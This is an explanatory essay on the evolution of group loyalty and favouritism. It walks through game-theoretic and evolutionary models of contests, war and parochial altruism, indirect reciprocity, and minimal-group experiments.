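| Competing pairs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Efforts replace each other fairly easily (elasticity 2)** | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
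| **Efforts depend on each other (elasticity 1/3)** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.11 |

A value above 1 means that people care more about their partner's payoff than their own. Loyalty generally increases with the number of rivals because Ben becomes less inclined to slacken when Ada works harder and, with three or more pairs, the rivals also cut back when they see her pair growing stronger. When efforts depend on each other, though, adding rivals eventually lowers loyalty slightly.

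At the other extreme, efforts simply add up, as they do when the guild pools money for its petition. Here Cheikbossian finds no stable level of loyalty. Each partner gains by being seen to care a little less than the other, because the other then pays more, so both care less and less until nobody spends anything. That outcome is unstable too, because someone who cared slightly more could win the prize with a tiny effort. So in a pooled fund, loyalty suffers more when people can see each other's preferences than when they can't.

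Evolving strong loyalty does not make pairs better off. With two pairs and a prize worth 100 to each winner, each player's expected payoff is 31.25 when stable loyalty is one half, 37.5 when everyone is selfish, and 41.7 when stable loyalty is minus one third. Cheikbossian's results cover only small departures from the prevailing level of loyalty, so they don't rule out that someone with very different preferences could do well.

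Konrad and Morath object that it is a strong assumption that people can see each other's preferences, and less plausible than assuming they can't. That seems right for strangers, but less so for partners who have worked together for years. With only two pairs, the result also holds under a much weaker assumption. A small change in Ada's loyalty doesn't change the rival pair's best effort, so only Ben's response matters.

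### When groups stay together and sometimes fight

People may also be loyal because they live among neighbours who resemble them. Alger and colleagues model a very large population divided into islands, each with n adults. The adults' payoffs determine how many children they have. Some children migrate, and all of them compete for a limited number of places on the island where they end up. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences.

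Because many children stay on their home island, neighbours often inherit their preferences from the same ancestor, so helping a neighbour tends to help pass on the preferences that led to the help. But the neighbour's children also compete with one's own for places on the island. When each generation dies before the next takes over, these two effects cancel exactly, and people behave selfishly in dealings over money or food. A loyalty of about 0.10 survives if half of the adults live on into the next period, one child in ten migrates, and each island has four adults.

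Alger and colleagues then add war, with each generation dying before the next. In every generation an island goes to war with probability r, and the richer an island is in total, the more likely it is to win. The losers die childless and the winners' children fill both islands. If m is the share of children who migrate, people act as if their loyalty were

r ÷ [r + 2m(2 − m)]

This holds for everyday dealings that only slightly affect how many children a person has. Strictly, the preferences that survive also include a concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way, but for small changes in behaviour this works like a loyalty of that size.

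With a war risk of 0.4 and one child in ten migrating, loyalty is 0.51. If half the children migrate, it falls to 0.21. Even if all of them migrate, so that neighbours no longer share an ancestor, loyalty is still 0.17, because a neighbour's wealth helps keep everyone on the island alive. With a war risk of 0.05 and half the children migrating, loyalty is 0.03. Group size doesn't affect loyalty, unlike in Konrad and Morath's model, so evidence on whether favouritism fades as groups grow could help to tell the two explanations apart.

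The two models also explain different behaviour. In Konrad and Morath's contest, people choose how hard to fight. In the island model, war comes by chance and people choose only how to treat one another in peacetime, which affects how rich their island is when war comes. The island model explains why neighbours would help each other produce more, but it doesn't directly explain why anyone would take risks in battle. Alger and colleagues suggest that if an island is only as strong as its poorest member, its people would be especially concerned for those who have little.

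Their last version replaces births with imitation and leaves out war. Each child either takes after its parent or looks for someone else to copy, usually on its own island, and better-off people attract more imitators. Loyalty becomes negative. It is about −0.07 when each island has four adults, each child has a 40 percent chance of taking after its parent, and one in ten of the rest looks to other islands. Neighbours compete for the same imitators, so each gains by being richer than the others.

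By the same logic, apprentices who copy their guild's most prosperous member will learn to free-ride. The effect is weaker when more apprentices copy their parents or members of other guilds, and it almost disappears in a very large guild, where each member has little influence on how the others compare.

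## Could war between groups have spread costly loyalty?

In the island model of Alger and colleagues, war comes by chance and the richer island tends to win. Charles Darwin had suggested that loyalty helps groups win more directly, because a tribe with many members ready to defend one another would defeat other tribes and spread at their expense. But free-riders who hang back are more likely to survive battle, so brave men should become rarer within every tribe, including the victorious ones. Darwin's idea works only if the success of brave tribes more than makes up for this loss.

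### Falling in both groups and rising overall

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, one with 80 loyal members and the other with 20. Everyone starts with 10 units of food and gains 5 units multiplied by the loyal share of their group. Each loyal member gives up 1 unit to provide this benefit. People then have children in proportion to the food they end up with, and the children take after their parents in loyalty.

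| | Mostly loyal group | Mostly selfish group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loyal share before** | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **Food of a loyal member** | 13 | 10 | |
| **Food of a selfish member** | 14 | 11 | |
| **Total food** | 1,320 | 1,080 | 2,400 |
| **Loyal share after** | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

In both groups, a loyal person ends up with 1 unit less than a selfish groupmate, so the loyal share of each group falls. But the loyal share of the whole population rises, because the mostly loyal group has 22 percent more children than the other.

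Biologists call this multilevel selection, because success within groups and success between groups both affect which traits spread. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the two effects. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, writes it in this form:

Δp = V_B × β_G + V_W × β_I

Δp is the change in the loyal share of the whole population. V_B is the variance in loyal share between groups, and V_W is the average variance in loyalty within groups. β_G is the effect of a group's loyal share on its members' average number of children. β_I is the effect of a person's own loyalty on how many children they have compared with their groupmates.

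In the example, V_B is 0.09 and V_W is 0.16. A fully loyal group would have 4 more units of food per person than a fully selfish one, and loyalty costs a member 1 unit relative to groupmates. Average food is 12 units, so

Δp = (0.09 × 4 − 0.16 × 1) ÷ 12 = 0.0167

Competition between the groups adds 3 percentage points to the loyal share and competition within them takes away 1.3.

The result depends on how different the groups are. If the loyal shares had been 60 and 40 percent, with everything else the same, the overall share would have fallen from 50 to 48.3 percent. Geneticists measure this difference with F, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. F is 0.36 in the earlier example and 0.04 in this one. Loyalty spreads if F ÷ (1 − F) is greater than the cost to a loyal member divided by the gain to the group, so F must be above 0.2 here.

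The gain would also be temporary if nothing kept the groups different. The share of loyal members falls within each group every generation, so if the two groups never mixed, split or fought, both would end up entirely selfish.

### When groups have no room to grow

The mostly loyal group gains in this example because it can grow. If each group's land could feed exactly 100 people, the loyal shares would still fall to 78.8 and 18.5 percent, but the groups would be the same size, so the overall share would fall to 48.7 percent. Loyal members would still make their group richer, but its extra children could only compete with one another for the same 100 places.

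Biologists call this the cancellation effect. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) say it happens because cooperators cannot "export" their cooperation to other places. More generally, according to *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier’s paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, altruism evolves only where people help one another on a smaller scale than they compete.

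War can create that difference in scale. If the two groups fight, the losers die childless, and the winners' children fill both territories, the overall loyal share becomes 78.8 percent when the mostly loyal group wins and 18.5 percent when it loses. On average, loyalty then spreads if the mostly loyal group wins more than about 52 percent of the time. Micheletti, Ruxton and Gardner (2020) argue in *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* that war can also encourage peacetime helping that has nothing to do with fighting, because conquest gives relatives more room.

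### Altruists, parochials and the wars they cause

This calculation takes the war for granted. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, wanted to explain the wars as well. They simulated a population in which people can differ in two inherited traits. Altruists pay a cost to benefit their group. Parochials are hostile to outsiders. This gives four types:

| | Parochial | Tolerant |
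|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Contributes at home and fights outsiders | Contributes at home and trades with outsiders |
| **Non-altruist** | Hostile to outsiders but won't risk death in a fight | Trades with outsiders and contributes nothing at home |

Altruism here is close to what earlier sections called loyalty, and parochialism is close to spite, except that a person either has each trait or doesn't.

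Choi and Bowles chose their model's numbers to resemble hunter-gatherer life before about 7,000 years ago. There are 20 groups, each with 26 adults of the same generation, and everyone starts as a tolerant non-altruist. In each generation, every group meets another. The probability that a meeting is peaceful is the tolerant share of one group times the tolerant share of the other, so two groups that are each half tolerant have a 75 percent chance of a hostile meeting. In a peaceful meeting, tolerant people gain from every tolerant person on the other side and parochials gain nothing.

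In the model from Choi and Bowles (2007), *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, hostility doesn't always lead to war, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. Suppose one group has 20 parochial altruists, who are its fighters, and the other has 15. The difference is 5 out of 26, or 19 percent, which is the chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war. The stronger group's chance of winning is then one half plus half that percentage, or about 60 percent, and otherwise the war is a draw.

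Whatever the outcome, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. If one side loses, each of its survivors, whether or not they fought, also dies with a probability of 2.5 times the difference, which is 48 percent in this example. The winning group's children then fill all the empty places on both sides.

After the wars, each altruist gives up 0.01 to provide a benefit of 0.02, which the group shares equally. Contributors get back less than 0.001 each, so they lose about 0.009. People become parents in proportion to their payoffs, and a child inherits each of the two traits separately, from one parent or the other, so the rules don't link altruism to hostility. A few children get a random type. A quarter of each group then migrates. A group can gain places only by conquest, so the cancellation effect prevents altruism from spreading peacefully.

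Over 50,000 generations, the population spends most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 15 percent of people are altruists, about 15 percent are parochials, and 4 percent are both, while 24 percent of meetings are hostile. In the warlike one, about 85 percent are altruists, about 85 percent are parochials, and two-thirds are both, while three-quarters of meetings are hostile. When chance moves the population far enough from its current condition, it can shift to the other in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

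Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread alone. Altruists in a tolerant population bear losses to help their groupmates and never conquer anyone. Parochials without altruists lose the gains from trade and have nobody willing to fight. Where both traits are common, groups with many fighters take over the land of groups with few. People need hostility to start the wars and altruism to win them, so loyalty and spite can't replace each other here, although they could in Konrad and Morath's contest.

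In Choi and Bowles's model, wars are most common when 40 to 70 percent of the population are parochial altruists, because groups are then most unequal. When nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, groups are evenly matched and fight less often. A warlike population can therefore persist with fewer deaths than one might expect. War in the model kills 3.6 percent of the population in each generation, less than a third of the archaeological and ethnographic estimate that Choi and Bowles use.

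Choi and Bowles report that parochial altruists, who do the fighting, could expect to have substantially more offspring if they switched to a tolerant or non-altruistic type, even allowing for the harm to their group's chances in war. Outsiders who lose a war do much worse than these fighters, and the winners gain by taking the places of the dead.

### Do the fighters gain, and are they relatives?

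*The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* (2014), a review of this literature, warns that the assumptions such models make about conflict may give fighters a direct benefit or make group members closely related. In either case, the fighters would be less altruistic than they look.

Under the rules above, fighting could directly benefit the fighter. Suppose a non-fighter in the group with 15 fighters joins them. The difference between the groups shrinks from 5 fighters to 4, so war becomes less likely, the group is less likely to lose if war comes, and fewer of the losers die. In a hostile meeting, the person's overall chance of dying falls from 5.5 to 5.1 percent, despite the 14 percent risk that every fighter runs in a war. In the stronger group, though, a non-fighter is in no danger, and joining the fighters brings a 3.2 percent chance of dying. Choi and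 Bowles answer that over the whole simulation the extra risk far outweighs the benefit. That seems a good answer for their numbers, but it wouldn't necessarily hold for smaller groups, where one more fighter makes a bigger difference.

Choi and Bowles had said that helping close kin plays no part in their result, because the groups are fairly large and people migrate and choose mates at random. Lehmann and Feldman (2008) examined this claim in *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* by solving a similar model mathematically. In their model, men can be belligerent, which makes their group more likely to attack, or brave, which makes it more likely to win. Both traits reduce the fitness of the men who have them, yet both can spread, which supports Choi and Bowles's main finding. But relatedness is crucial. Their formulas imply that, in groups of 26 men and 26 women with a quarter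 migrating, setting relatedness to zero more than halves the largest fitness loss at which either trait can still spread. This assumes that each group attacks once in five generations, wins half the time and then fills half of the conquered places.

In Choi and Bowles's model, most children stay in the group where they were born, so groupmates become related, as in the island model, even though families aren't deliberately placed together. With groups of 26 and a quarter of people migrating, this would keep F at about 0.05 even without war. The two sides agree that parochial altruism can spread and disagree mostly about why. The reason matters because it predicts when the process should fail. Larger groups and more migration both lower relatedness, so if the process depends on relatedness, they should make it more likely to fail.

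Lehmann and Feldman's formula shows how migration limits the spread of bravery. One example is a form of bravery that would add 10 percentage points to a group's chance of winning if every man had it, in groups of 50 men and 50 women, with wars as before. If one young adult in ten migrates, the trait can spread as long as it reduces each man's expected offspring by less than about 1.6 percent per battle. If one in four migrates, the limit is about 0.7 percent. Bravery also spreads at least twice as easily as belligerence, because it helps in both attack and defence.

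Choi and Bowles found that larger groups and more migration make parochial altruists rarer, while heavier losses among the defeated make them more common. As the death rate among fighters rises, war deaths first increase and then fall, because few people willing to fight are left. Dyble similarly concluded from simulations published in 2021 that whether war can spread altruism depends heavily on how the population is divided into groups and on how many fighters and civilians die.

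### How deadly were the wars of foragers?

Since the result depends so much on the numbers, we need estimates of the real ones. Bowles collected evidence on causes of death from 15 archaeological studies and 8 ethnographic studies of hunter-gatherers. War accounted for about 14 percent of adult deaths on average, but the figure ranged from zero at a site in Niger to 46 percent at one in Nubia.

Bowles then worked out the largest cost that an altruistic trait could impose on its bearer and still spread. The cost is a fraction of the person's expected offspring:

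c* = 2 × k × v × [F ÷ (1 − F) + 1 ÷ n]

Here k is the chance that, in a given generation, a group fights a decisive war, in which the winner takes all the loser's land. Since groups lose half of these wars on average, Bowles sets k at twice the share of deaths due to war. The number v is how steeply a group's chance of winning rises with its share of altruists, and n is the number of adults of one generation. The 2 is there because a winning group doubles in size.

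Bowles took v to be 2 and n to be 26 for three neighbouring peoples of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where F is 0.04.

| | Murngin | Tiwi | Anbara |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of adult deaths due to war** | 21% | 10% | 4.5% |
| **Largest cost that can spread** | 13.3% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| **The same without the altruist's own gain** | 6.9% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

Without competition between groups, a cost of 3 percent is large enough to reduce altruists from 90 to 10 percent of a group in about 150 generations. The last row leaves out 1 ÷ n, the altruist's own share in the group's better chance of winning. This direct benefit accounts for nearly half of the limit, so the review's first warning partly applies here too.

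Bowles also describes a warrior who has a 20 percent chance of dying in a war that the group wins, while everyone on the losing side dies anyway. With average war deaths, this bravery lowers the warrior's fitness by 2.8 percent. Because the warrior takes this risk only in war, more frequent wars raise the loss and the benefit in the same proportion. Whether the trait spreads therefore depends on how much groups differ and how much bravery helps them win, not on the amount of war. In Arnhem Land, if we ignore the warrior's own gain, the trait spreads only if v is above 1.2. The amount of war matters more for traits that lower fitness in peacetime, such as sharing food.

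We know least about v, which measures how much a larger share of altruists improves a group's chance of winning. Bowles says there is no way to estimate it for hunter-gatherers. If v is 2 and two groups differ by 10 percentage points in their share of altruists, the group with more altruists wins 60 percent of the time. If v is 1.2, it wins 56 percent of the time. Neither value is implausible, but the argument works only if altruists make at least that much difference.

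The figures for war deaths are also uncertain. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish a burial site with signs of violence, and a skeleton often doesn't show whether the killer came from another group. But many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. Army surgeons' records from the wars against Native Americans suggest that fewer than a third of arrows struck bone. Bowles concludes only that, for many groups and for long periods, lethal conflict may have been frequent enough to support costly altruism.

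### Customs instead of genes

Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes they hypothesize exist, and they point out that teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. Experiments such as those of Böhm and colleagues, covered in a later section, can test whether the two attitudes occur together in living people.

The model may work better for customs. Neighbouring peoples differ much more in customs than in genes, which raises F, so Bowles argues that his conclusion applies more strongly to learned behaviour. Migrants also keep their genes but may adopt their new group's customs. Lehmann and Feldman find that belligerence and bravery could spread in groups of any size when migrants do so.

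But their conclusion covers only learning in which people don't prefer to copy some people over others. If people copy whoever is richest among their neighbours, loyalty suffers, as it did in the imitation version of the island model. For loyalty to be a custom, people must therefore learn it because their group practises it, or because the group rewards it and punishes those who ignore it.

Rewards and punishments might explain self-sacrifice in war without any evolved taste for it. *Intergroup aggression in chimpanzees and war in nomadic hunter-gatherers* proposes that humans and chimpanzees are equally averse to risk when they fight, and that people sacrifice themselves, when they do, because of cultural systems of reward, punishment and coercion. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* explains war entirely through people serving their own reproductive interests, and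 its predictions fit the broad patterns in ethnography and archaeology well. These papers don't refute Choi and Bowles, but they mean that frequent war among foragers is not by itself evidence for parochial altruism.

### Raiders and producers

More recent models suggest that war can also weaken cooperation within groups. *Evolution of warfare by resource raiding favors polymorphism in belligerence and bravery* (Mullon and Lehmann, 2022) models groups that raid each other for food or other goods instead of land. People can differ in how much they contribute to the common store, how inclined they are to raid, and how much effort they put into attack and into defence.

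Raiding reduces contributions because people have less reason to add to a store that others may take. If every group tries to raid another in each period and has a 50 percent chance of success, contributions fall to about 47 percent of their level without raids. Greater relatedness makes people help more at home but also raid more. When attacking takes few resources, the extra raiding outweighs the extra help and everyone ends up poorer.

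The population also tends to split into two types, which Mullon and Lehmann call Hawks and Doves. Hawks are keen to raid and put effort into attack, while Doves do neither but still help defend their group. The split arises when fighting twice is more than twice as burdensome as fighting once, because groups full of Hawks often have to raid and defend at the same time. If people who are good at fighting are worse at producing, Hawks contribute little to the common store and live partly off what Doves put into it. This is almost the reverse of Choi and Bowles's parochial altruists, who fight abroad and contribute at home. The difference may come from what winners gain. Taking over land lets the winners' children escape competition with one another, while stolen food mostly supports more children who compete for the same places at home.

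In Mullon and Lehmann's model, as in the earlier ones, the selection pressure on every trait is roughly inversely proportional to group size, so genetic models of this kind apply to small societies. They do little to explain why a citizen would die for a nation of millions, unless culture is the main cause.

Ispolatov and colleagues model groups of about 100 people arranged in a ring. People play a prisoner's dilemma with their groupmates, and each group also plays one with its two neighbouring groups, where a more cooperative group benefits its neighbours at its own expense. Selfish people do better within groups, and selfish groups do better against their neighbours. Cooperation still survives if groups replace one another locally, for example when a group dies out and the more successful of its two neighbours splits and takes its place. Choosing the best or worst groups from the whole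 population, without this local competition, does not have the same effect. The surviving cooperators do not favour their own group, because the same trait makes them generous to both groupmates and neighbouring groups.

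## Does favouring one's own group pay without a rival?

In the models so far, loyalty is an advantage because it helps a group take things such as a charter, land or food from other groups. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi thought that favouritism could also arise without a threat from another group. In his account, group members help one another because word spreads within the group about who helps, and those who refuse lose the help of the rest. Outsiders get less because they take no part in this exchange, even if nobody wishes them ill.

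### Help that comes back from someone else

Biologists call it direct reciprocity when Ada helps Ben and Ben later helps Ada. Under indirect reciprocity, Ada helps Ben and her reward comes from Dora, another guild member who has heard about it. Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2010), in *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism*, explain that such helping can spread if enough people are conditional altruists, who help those who help others and refuse those who don't.

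The share of conditional altruists needed to make helping worthwhile depends on how likely they are to know how others behaved. As before, suppose that a helper loses 1 and the person helped gains 3. A share k of the guild are conditional altruists, and the rest help nobody. Each conditional altruist has a chance i of knowing how Ada behaved, and otherwise gives her the benefit of the doubt. If Ada helps, she loses 1 and can expect to gain 3k. If she refuses, she loses nothing and can expect to gain 3k(1 − i). Helping therefore leaves her better off if k × i is greater than one third. If everyone in the guild is a conditional altruist, more than a third of them have to know how she behaved. If only half are, more than two-thirds of that half have to know.

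News about how people behave also has to be fairly detailed. In a model that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1998, people look only at what a person did last. If Ben refuses to help a known miser, he looks like a miser himself, so people who punish misers suffer for it. Later models avoid this by letting people consider whom Ben refused and how that person had behaved. Members of a small guild might be able to keep track of this, but city dwellers probably couldn't. Mifune and colleagues add that what a stranger knows about Ada is unlikely to reach anyone she will deal with later.

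Suppose news travels only inside the guild, and Ada has ten exchanges a year with members and ten with outsiders. In each exchange, both people can help or refuse. Members help her as long as she helps members, but outsiders refuse because they have no reputation to protect with her. She gets 20 by helping only members and 10 by helping everyone. If she refuses everyone, she gets nothing once word is out. But if news travelled throughout the town, everyone, including Ada, could get 40 by helping everyone else. Favouritism is her best rule only because news doesn't travel outside the guild.

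Clara's complaint is also weaker than it was over the foreman's post. Either Ben or Clara was going to get that post, so Clara lost it when Ada appointed Ben. In these exchanges, each act of help creates 2 units, and Clara misses out on exchanges that she and Ada would have had only if they trusted each other. She is no poorer than she would be in a town of strangers with no guilds.

### A default that makes the cheaper mistake

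Yamagishi and colleagues named their theory bounded generalized reciprocity, "generalized" because any member can return a favour and "bounded" because only members do. They also proposed that people have a group heuristic, meaning that by default they treat any group they share with someone as this kind of exchange. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, describe helping a fellow member as a "ticket" into the exchange.

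A selfish member might prefer to help only when someone will find out, but she often can't tell whether anyone will. She loses much more if she wrongly assumes that no one will find out than if she wrongly assumes that someone will. Suppose she loses 1 by helping and 10 by being excluded from the guild's help.

| | Refusal would stay secret | Refusal would become known |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada helps** | −1 | −1 |
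| **Ada refuses** | 0 | −10 |

Helping by default is better when

chance that a refusal becomes known × loss from exclusion > cost of helping

With these numbers, that means any chance above 10 percent. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning error management. When people can't avoid mistakes altogether, a good rule leads them to make the less harmful kind more often, as a smoke alarm does when it goes off for burnt toast.

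Learning in advance whether a refusal would become known is worthwhile only if doing so lowers a member's payoff very little. The same was true of checking who would repay Ada when she helped 100 members. If a refusal has a 20 percent chance of becoming known, finding out must lower the member's payoff by less than 0.8 per occasion.

The figure of 10 assumes that Ada expects five more exchanges, each worth 2 to her. If she expected only one more, she would lose only 2 by being excluded, and should help only if the chance of discovery were above 50 percent. A member about to leave town for good would lose nothing by being excluded. Fear of exclusion gives Ada no reason to help Clara, even if everyone would hear of a refusal, because the guild doesn't exclude members for refusing outsiders.

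The argument assumes that members exclude people who refuse to favour the group. It also has to explain why people would favour their group by default in a laboratory, among strangers they will never meet again. The explanation, which Aumann also gives for the ultimatum game, is that a rule that works well in ordinary life works badly in an unusual setting. That could explain away almost any result. But the heuristic can be tested, because unlike simple fondness for the group, it should stop affecting people's choices when they get a clear sign that their reputation among insiders is not at stake.

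### Groups formed over paintings

Researchers usually study this question with minimal groups. They ask participants which of several paintings they prefer, often by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky, and then tell them that they belong to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group. The members don't meet or talk, and the groups have no history. In Tajfel's version, schoolboys divided points between two other boys whom they knew only by a number and a group. A Lumen Learning textbook reports that they treated two boys from the same group about equally, but might give 8 points to a boy from their own group and 3 to a boy from the other. Tajfel attributed this pattern to a compromise between a norm of fairness and a norm of favouring one's group.

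The boys could not give points to themselves, but they may still have acted out of self-interest. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* points out that each boy knew he would receive whatever the others gave him, so he could hope that his group would favour him as he favoured it. Favouritism disappeared in the 1993 experiment that removed this hope.

Later experiments changed only what the partner knew. *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, published by Jin and Yamagishi in 1997. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with a member of their own group. In one condition both players knew that they shared a group, and in the other only the participant knew. Participants favoured insiders when both knew, but otherwise helped them about as often as they helped outsiders.

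That result has two possible explanations. If Ben doesn't know that Ada is a fellow member, she has less reason to expect his help and less reason to care what he thinks of her. The first explanation doesn't apply in two other games. Yamagishi and Mifune used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other can only accept the division, so the divider doesn't depend on the other's help. Dividers favoured insiders only when the recipient knew they shared a group, whereas Brent Simpson's rival theory, that sharing a group makes people less greedy, predicts favouritism whether or not the recipient knows. In *Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity*, 89 participants moved second in a prisoner's dilemma, after a first player who had already helped fully. They too favoured insiders only when the first player knew their group.

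People who worry more about their reputation seem to favour insiders more. Mifune and Yamagishi (2015), in *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation*, tested 92 non-students and again found favouritism only under shared knowledge. It was stronger among those who feared being judged badly. Kajiwara, Myowa and Mifune, in *Trait Negative Reputational Concerns Among In-Group Members and In-Group Favoritism*, found a similar link among 176 participants when reputation was at stake, although their prisoner's dilemmas were hypothetical.

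### A pair of painted eyes

If the heuristic responds to signs of being watched, a picture of eyes alone might trigger it. Mifune and colleagues tested this in the dictator game, under the condition in which favouritism had previously disappeared. Allocators peeled the label showing their own group off the decision sheet, so they could be sure the recipient would never see it. Their computer screens showed a pair of eyes in kabuki make-up.

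In the first experiment, 84 allocators could each keep 800, 600 or 450 of 900 yen. Of the 42 who faced an insider, 27 split the money equally, compared with 18 of the 42 who faced an outsider. The second experiment let 140 allocators divide the money as they liked and showed them either eyes or a picture of a green field. Allocators favoured insiders only when they saw the eyes.

This test is ingenious but fragile. The difference between the two screens was only just statistically significant, as chance alone would produce one so large about 4 percent of the time. The eyes raised the average gift to insiders and lowered the average gift to outsiders by similar amounts, but neither change was clear by itself. In 2017, Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled many studies of this kind and found that images of eyes don't generally make people more generous. The experiments on shared knowledge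 are better evidence, because Yamagishi's group repeated them across several games.

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled the literature and found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations on average. If cooperation followed a bell curve, a person dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than a person dealing with an outsider about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no favouritism. The difference was larger when players depended on each other and when both knew they shared a group. It was smaller when the players moved one after the other, which fits the idea that people help insiders partly because they have to guess what the other player will do.

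Balliet and colleagues also found that people give insiders extra help but generally don't treat outsiders worse than they would treat a stranger. Yamagishi's theory predicts this, because it treats outsiders simply as people outside the exchange. The finding fits badly with the hostile parochialism that Choi and Bowles's simulated wars produced, at least as a description of how people treat outsiders when there is no conflict.

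But some favouritism remained even in dictator games. Some of it may reflect concern for reputation, because many dictators knew that the recipient would learn their group, and some may be plain attachment to the group. Makimura and Yamagishi (2003), in *Ongoing group interaction, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation*, repeated the 1993 experiment with groups whose members had been interacting, and this time favouritism survived when nobody could return the favour. The result did not fit Yamagishi's theory or its main competitor, social identity theory, which holds that people favour a group because they come to see it as part of themselves. Minimal-group experiments may therefore be better evidence of how favouritism starts between strangers than of how it works in a guild whose members have worked together for years.

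### Sharing one group or two

Under the group heuristic, Ben belongs to an exchange with Ada if they share a group, and sharing a second group shouldn't matter. Imada, Ito and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context*. They told American students that they had been sorted twice, by their taste in art and by how they estimated the number of dots in a picture, but told all of them that they belonged to Group A and Group Y. The students then imagined having 300 cents and chose how much to send to each of four partners, knowing that the amount sent would double. The analysis covered 367 students.

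| Partner | Average sent | Average expected in return |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares both groups** | 209 | 201 |
| **Shares only the dot group** | 181 | 165 |
| **Shares only the art group** | 170 | 153 |
| **Shares neither** | 168 | 145 |

Students sent the most money to partners who shared both of their groups. A single shared group added 2 or 13 cents, and the second added another 28 or 39. One shared group therefore had very little effect, although the theory predicts that it should produce nearly all of the increase. A study by Uğurlar and colleagues also found that two shared groups brought more help than one, both with minimal groups and with real ones such as ethnicity and political ideology.

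The theory could perhaps be adjusted to fit. Someone who shares two groups with Ada is more likely to know the people she deals with, so each group they share would raise the chance that a refusal becomes known. But worry about reputation should then explain why students sent more to some partners, and Imada and colleagues found no support for that. Students who identified more with their groups didn't favour them more either, though social identity theory would suggest they should. The students' expectations of their partners explained part of the difference in what they sent. However, the money and partners were imaginary, so no partner could damage a student's reputation.

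### When both players want to cooperate

Earlier experiments assumed the second step of Yamagishi's theory without testing it. In this step, people treat a prisoner's dilemma with an insider as though they had nothing to gain by cheating, so they want to help as long as they expect help. Imagawa and colleagues therefore had people play a stag hunt, a game in which there really is nothing to gain by cheating. A player who chooses B gets 100 yen whatever the other does. A player who chooses A gets 200 yen if the other also chooses A, and nothing otherwise. A is the better bet for anyone who thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to choose it.

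The 287 participants, recruited online in Japan, were all told they belonged to the Klee group. They played once with a supposed Klee member, once with a Kandinsky member and once with someone whose group was undisclosed. After each choice, they predicted what their partner would do.

| | Own group | Undisclosed | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose A** | 78% | 71% | 66% |
| **Expected the partner to choose A** | 81% | 71% | 67% |
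| **Average payoff if partners chose at the same rate** | 144 yen | 130 yen | 121 yen |

People who expected more from insiders than from outsiders were far more likely to favour insiders, while a separate measure of how much they cared about each partner's payoff did not predict favouritism. People made their predictions after choosing, so some may have predicted whatever justified their choice.

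Favouritism gains people little here, as the payoffs in the last row show. If they met insiders and outsiders equally often, they would average 132 yen, compared with 130 if they treated everyone like a partner whose group was undisclosed. If everyone always chose A, each would get 200. Even with the other group, A had the higher expected payoff, about 132 yen if the partner chooses A two times in three. People who chose B for safety were too pessimistic, if outsiders are much like them.

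People cooperated less with the other group than with partners of undisclosed group, which Imagawa and colleagues hadn't expected. They call this result hard to explain with existing theories and possibly a fluke. A simpler explanation is that a partner of undisclosed group has a good chance of being an insider. If that chance is one half, and people treat such a partner as a mixture of insider and outsider, they should choose A about 72 percent of the time, and they chose it 71 percent of the time. If this explanation is right, the experiment provides no evidence that people treat outsiders worse than someone they know belongs to no group.

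### Can a meaningless label make favouritism spread?

Simulations that test whether favouritism would spread without war seem to give contradictory results. In the simplest case, two people meet once, each carrying an arbitrary label, such as a coloured badge, that has no connection with how they behave. In 2015, Fredrik Jansson examined all the basic two-person games of this kind and found that favouritism towards people with the same badge can evolve in coordination games, where each player does best by matching the other, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

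A badge can change what people expect of each other, but not the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate is best whatever the other person does, so expectations make no difference. In Imagawa and colleagues' game, each person does best by matching the partner's choice of A or B. People with the same badge may therefore settle on A while people with different badges settle on B. Nobody gains by breaking either habit alone, so both can persist even though everyone would be richer if they all chose A with everybody.

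Yet in Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's 2006 simulation, favouritism spread in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Agents of four colours live on a grid and can help neighbours of their own colour, of other colours, both or neither. Helping lowers an agent's chance of having a child by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3. Children inherit their parent's colour and helping habits, apart from rare mutations, and live in a free place next to the parent. About three-quarters of the agents end up helping only their own colour.

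The difference is that colour is informative here. As in the island model, neighbours are often relatives, so a neighbour of the same colour is likely to have the same habits. Helping takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to the neighbour, so it tends to spread if neighbours of the same colour share the habit more than about a third of the time. Agents who help everyone also do well among their relatives, but they lose out at the border with another colour, where they help neighbours who give them nothing. Hammond and Axelrod's agents never fight, but their families compete for empty places, so the model does include rivals.

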